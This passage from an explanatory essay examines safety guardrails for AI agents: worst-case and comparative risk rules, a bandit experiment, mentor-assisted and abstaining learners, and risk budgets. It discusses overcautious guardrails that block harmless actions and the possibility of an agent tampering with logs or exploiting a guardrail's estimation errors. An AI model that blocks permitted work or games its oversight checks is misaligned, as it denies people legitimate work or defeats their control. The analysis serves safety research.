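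A low α can also help prevent tampering with the log. As long as recording works, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the log shows harm fit the log equally well. With a low enough α, both are very likely to stay in the plausible set until recording first fails. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, a guardrail that checks both theories could block the first attempt to tamper.

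### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Their bandit had 10 arms, each described by 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. The agent initially gave equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and updated the probabilities after each reward.

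If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was close to the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. Because an explosion ended the episode, the agent made every decision without having seen one in that episode. It could use only the size of earlier rewards, much like a company that measures its near misses.

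The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several thresholds. They gave one guardrail the true probability of an explosion to show how well a guardrail would work with a perfect estimate.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability (cheating) | almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | the benchmark |
| Posterior average | none at low thresholds, many at higher ones | generally below the benchmark at higher thresholds |
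| Worst case, α near 0 | few, even at high thresholds | low, because it rejected almost every arm |
| Worst case, α near 1 | many, because it rarely rejected an arm | higher, until early explosions cut episodes short |
| Largest posterior times harm | few | low |

The many explosions under the cheating guardrail come from the threshold. If every arm chosen has a 10% chance of exploding, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%. Even a perfect estimate doesn't protect an agent if its threshold is set without considering how many times the agent will act.

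For middle values of α, the worst-case rule did about as well as the average, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule on performance. Its advantage is the guarantee, but the agent did very little when α was near 0, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005 because each hidden list had a prior of 1 in 1,024.

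In a separate test, an agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail or explosions to stop it. At larger values of α, the worst-case estimate was at or above the true probability far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. Most of the overestimates were for safer arms, where they matter least.

The bandit was an easy case because the researchers could calculate every posterior exactly and knew the true theory was among the candidates. For a real system, they suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior and quickly find the most alarming plausible theory. Both steps introduce errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them. A network trained this way could also fail on unfamiliar harms, as the guard models did in the earlier tests.

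### When caution blocks every new action

Suppose the company values a total loss at $1 billion, and its predictor gives every new kind of action at least a one in a million chance of causing one, to allow for mistakes in the model. Any new action then has an expected loss of at least $1,000. A job that would save $50 of disk space fails this test, and so does a new script that checks whether the backups are readable. The worst-case rule is stricter. If one plausible theory gives every new action a 20% chance of causing a total loss, each has an expected loss of $200 million under this rule.

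Such a guardrail also prevents the system from collecting evidence that could correct it. If it blocks an action, the system never records that action being taken without harm, so the estimate stays the same. More data about other actions may not help either, because any harm-free log of past actions is consistent with the theory that only untried actions are dangerous.

Raising α would remove many of these theories, but this is safe only if the true theory is not one of those removed. Lowering the floor assumes the model is more reliable than the company has been able to show. The other proposals change what the guardrail compares or bring in information from outside the log.

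### Comparing the action with doing nothing

The Scientist AI guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues defined in 2026, measures how much an output would add to the risk. Let $p_1$ be the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer, and $p_0$ the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail calculates the increase in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \max\left\{0,\; \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right\}$$

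and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a set limit. Applied to the company's agent, with running an action in place of releasing an answer, this solves the problem of the floor. If reading a file and doing nothing both carry a one in a million chance of disaster, Δ is 0 and the agent may read the file. For the duplicate-file tool, with an average of 0.002 against a background of one in a million, Δ is 7.6. A limit of 0.7, which allows the odds of harm to double, would block it.

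However, the company's losses depend on absolute changes in probability, while log-odds measure relative ones. An action that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million has a Δ of 4.6, so the same limit blocks it, although it adds almost no risk. The limit allows an action that raises the probability from 10% to 18%, because its Δ is only 0.68. The paper prevents infinite log-odds by replacing any probability below a small number ε with ε. This also removes tiny increases, but someone has to choose ε. If ε were 1 in a million, an increase from 1 in a billion to 1 in 2 million would count as no increase. Over 100,000 exposures, a probability of 1 in 2 million would amount to about a 5% chance of a total loss.

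The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent needs a conservative default action. For the company, doing nothing may be dangerous. Under one of the earlier theories, the backup store's protection stops working once the store is more than 95% full. If the guardrail blocks every clean-up job, the store keeps filling, $p_0$ rises, and a risky clean-up begins to look acceptable by comparison. A better default would be to stop making new backups and call an engineer.

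Small increases can also compound. If each of 1,000 answers multiplies the odds of harm by 1.01, every one of them passes, but together they could multiply the odds by about 21,000. The paper therefore sets a second limit, on the total increase over the deployment compared with always withholding. Keeping each answer below its own limit doesn't guarantee that the total stays below the second limit, so the designers have to check the total separately or assume it stays below.

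The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that hides harm. For groups of predictors with similar training losses, the upper bound on the probability of a dangerous one is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the most that training can multiply that share. The argument that this bound is small applies to harms that require either many coordinated underestimates or very large ones. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, so the guardrail has to miss the danger 10,000 times. But the company could lose everything through one wrongly approved deletion, and a modest underestimate would be enough to approve it if the true probability of harm is close to the guardrail's limit.

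Researchers can't calculate either number directly. They could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim. Parts of the design, including the step that turns ordinary text into statements the predictor can learn from, exist only as a list of requirements.

For harms missing from the data, the most important limit is that the paper's argument measures safety against the ideal posterior, the one a perfect Bayesian would reach from the same data and prior. Whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems". If it gives theory B a probability of 1 in a billion, a perfectly honest predictor will approve the duplicate-file tool. The guarantee that the predictor approaches this ideal is also only statistical, so it allows overconfident answers to queries that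 are rare in deployment, and a question about an unprecedented disaster is likely to be one of those.

### Asking a mentor

A person who can demonstrate safe behaviour provides information that the log lacks. Bengio and colleagues suggest such demonstrations as a possible remedy for overcaution, citing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. The paper's pessimistic agent considers a set of plausible models of the world, judges each plan by its expected reward in the model where it does worst, and chooses the plan that does best on this measure. Alone, the agent would avoid almost anything untried, so it can also let a mentor act. It learns from watching the mentor take actions it would never have risked, and over time it defers less often. This approach takes up the mentor's time, and the agent forgoes any reward from plans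 that look good in most models but terrible in one.

Methods of this kind need a prior that includes the true model, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. A short list of possible worlds meets both conditions but is seldom realistic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) tried to do without a prior in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent faces T situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, only the mentor's answers. It aims to get through all T situations nearly as safely as the mentor would.

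An assumption called local generalisation replaces the prior. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action was right in one situation, copying it in another adds risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent needs a way to measure this distance but does not need to know L.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that safety is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking for help at a steady rate. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million situations and 1,000 requests for help, and L is 1 when the whole range of possible situations has length 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections because it never asks for help there. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000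 chance of catastrophe, but the agent makes hundreds of thousands of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 80,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern from a known and limited class. It can then use a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It asks for help at random moments, and also whenever the situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action. As T grows, the share of situations in which the agent asks for help and its extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero.

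They can shrink very slowly. The table shows how the two bounds scale when T is a million. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the entries give orders of growth rather than forecasts.

| Features needed to describe a situation | Requests for help | Extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 530,000 | 28% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

At two minutes each, 100,000 requests would take staff about 3,300 hours. The computation is a bigger obstacle, because the algorithm has to keep track of a set of candidate patterns. For one feature and a pattern class of only moderate complexity (a VC dimension of 10), the paper's upper bound on the size of that set is about 10⁵⁶. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely with help, but the company could not run this algorithm as written.

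Local generalisation can also fail exactly where an unseen harm begins. A deletion request when the backup store is 94% full looks almost the same as one at 96%, but on the earlier theory only the second gets past the protection. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. Their reply is that a good description of the situation would place spots just below and just above that size far apart. That would work, but only if whoever designs the description knows about the jump, and the company lacks that knowledge for a harm that has never happened.

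The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. An untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent failure, and an agent without help cannot tell which. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor on average while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and no situation recurs exactly. They contrast this with earlier reward guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, which measure performance from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still count as doing well.

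All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, who can help with a harm missing from the data only by knowing something that isn't in the data. If the company's engineers also believe that the duplicate-file tool ignores backups, they will approve it, and the agent will learn that such tools are safe.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may not be available when thousands of agents are running at night. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only abstain or follow an existing policy. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in familiar conditions, and its reward changes only gradually as conditions become less familiar.

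Caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first input, however strange, can have an infinite expected loss. Caution also has provable limits. If every input is far from familiar conditions, the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would be beneficial, so it has to keep abstaining and may miss a large reward.

The algorithm draws a boundary around familiar conditions and always abstains outside it. It divides the space inside into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. The radius of the boundary grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so it is about 14 units for a million inputs and 21 for a billion. If the agent's inputs come independently from a fixed source, its average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks towards zero.

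Liaw and Plaut attribute the reward lost outside the boundary to the agent's caution. The size of the loss depends on how often strange inputs occur. If the chance of an input at least r units away falls only as 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of a million inputs, however well the policy would have done on them. The algorithm also requires advance information about how quickly rewards can change and how noisy they are.

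This method suits harms that an agent can learn about from moderate losses. Inside the boundary, the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it and being penalised. The theory assumes that results for the same input vary only mildly around their average, which rules out an action that works 999,999 times and then causes a total loss. The company could use the boundary to decide when its agent should stop, but it would still need another reason to believe that actions within the boundary cannot cause a total loss.

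### Spending a limited amount of risk

A company can also start from the total risk it will accept. Suppose it allows a 1% chance of a total loss over the next million actions, of which 100,000 are exposures. Dividing that 1% equally among the exposures gives a limit of 1 in 10 million for each. The estimated risk per exposure is 1 in a million under the causal model and 1 in 100,000 under Laplace's rule. Both exceed the limit, so a guardrail that enforced it would block every exposure.

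Bengio and colleagues mention dividing a total limit on risk among individual decisions, either equally or through a running budget, but leave the details to future work. A running budget would let the company accept more risk on an important job and less on routine ones. This approach relies more heavily on the estimates than comparing each action with doing nothing, because an error that is the same for every action cancels out only in the comparison.

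The company can also reduce the number of exposures. If only 10,000 jobs receive credentials for the backups, the causal model's estimate implies a total risk of 1%, and the work can go ahead. Under Laplace's estimate, only 1,000 jobs could have credentials. This assumes the jobs that keep their credentials are no more dangerous than average, so the company should first withdraw credentials from jobs that delete files or run new tools.
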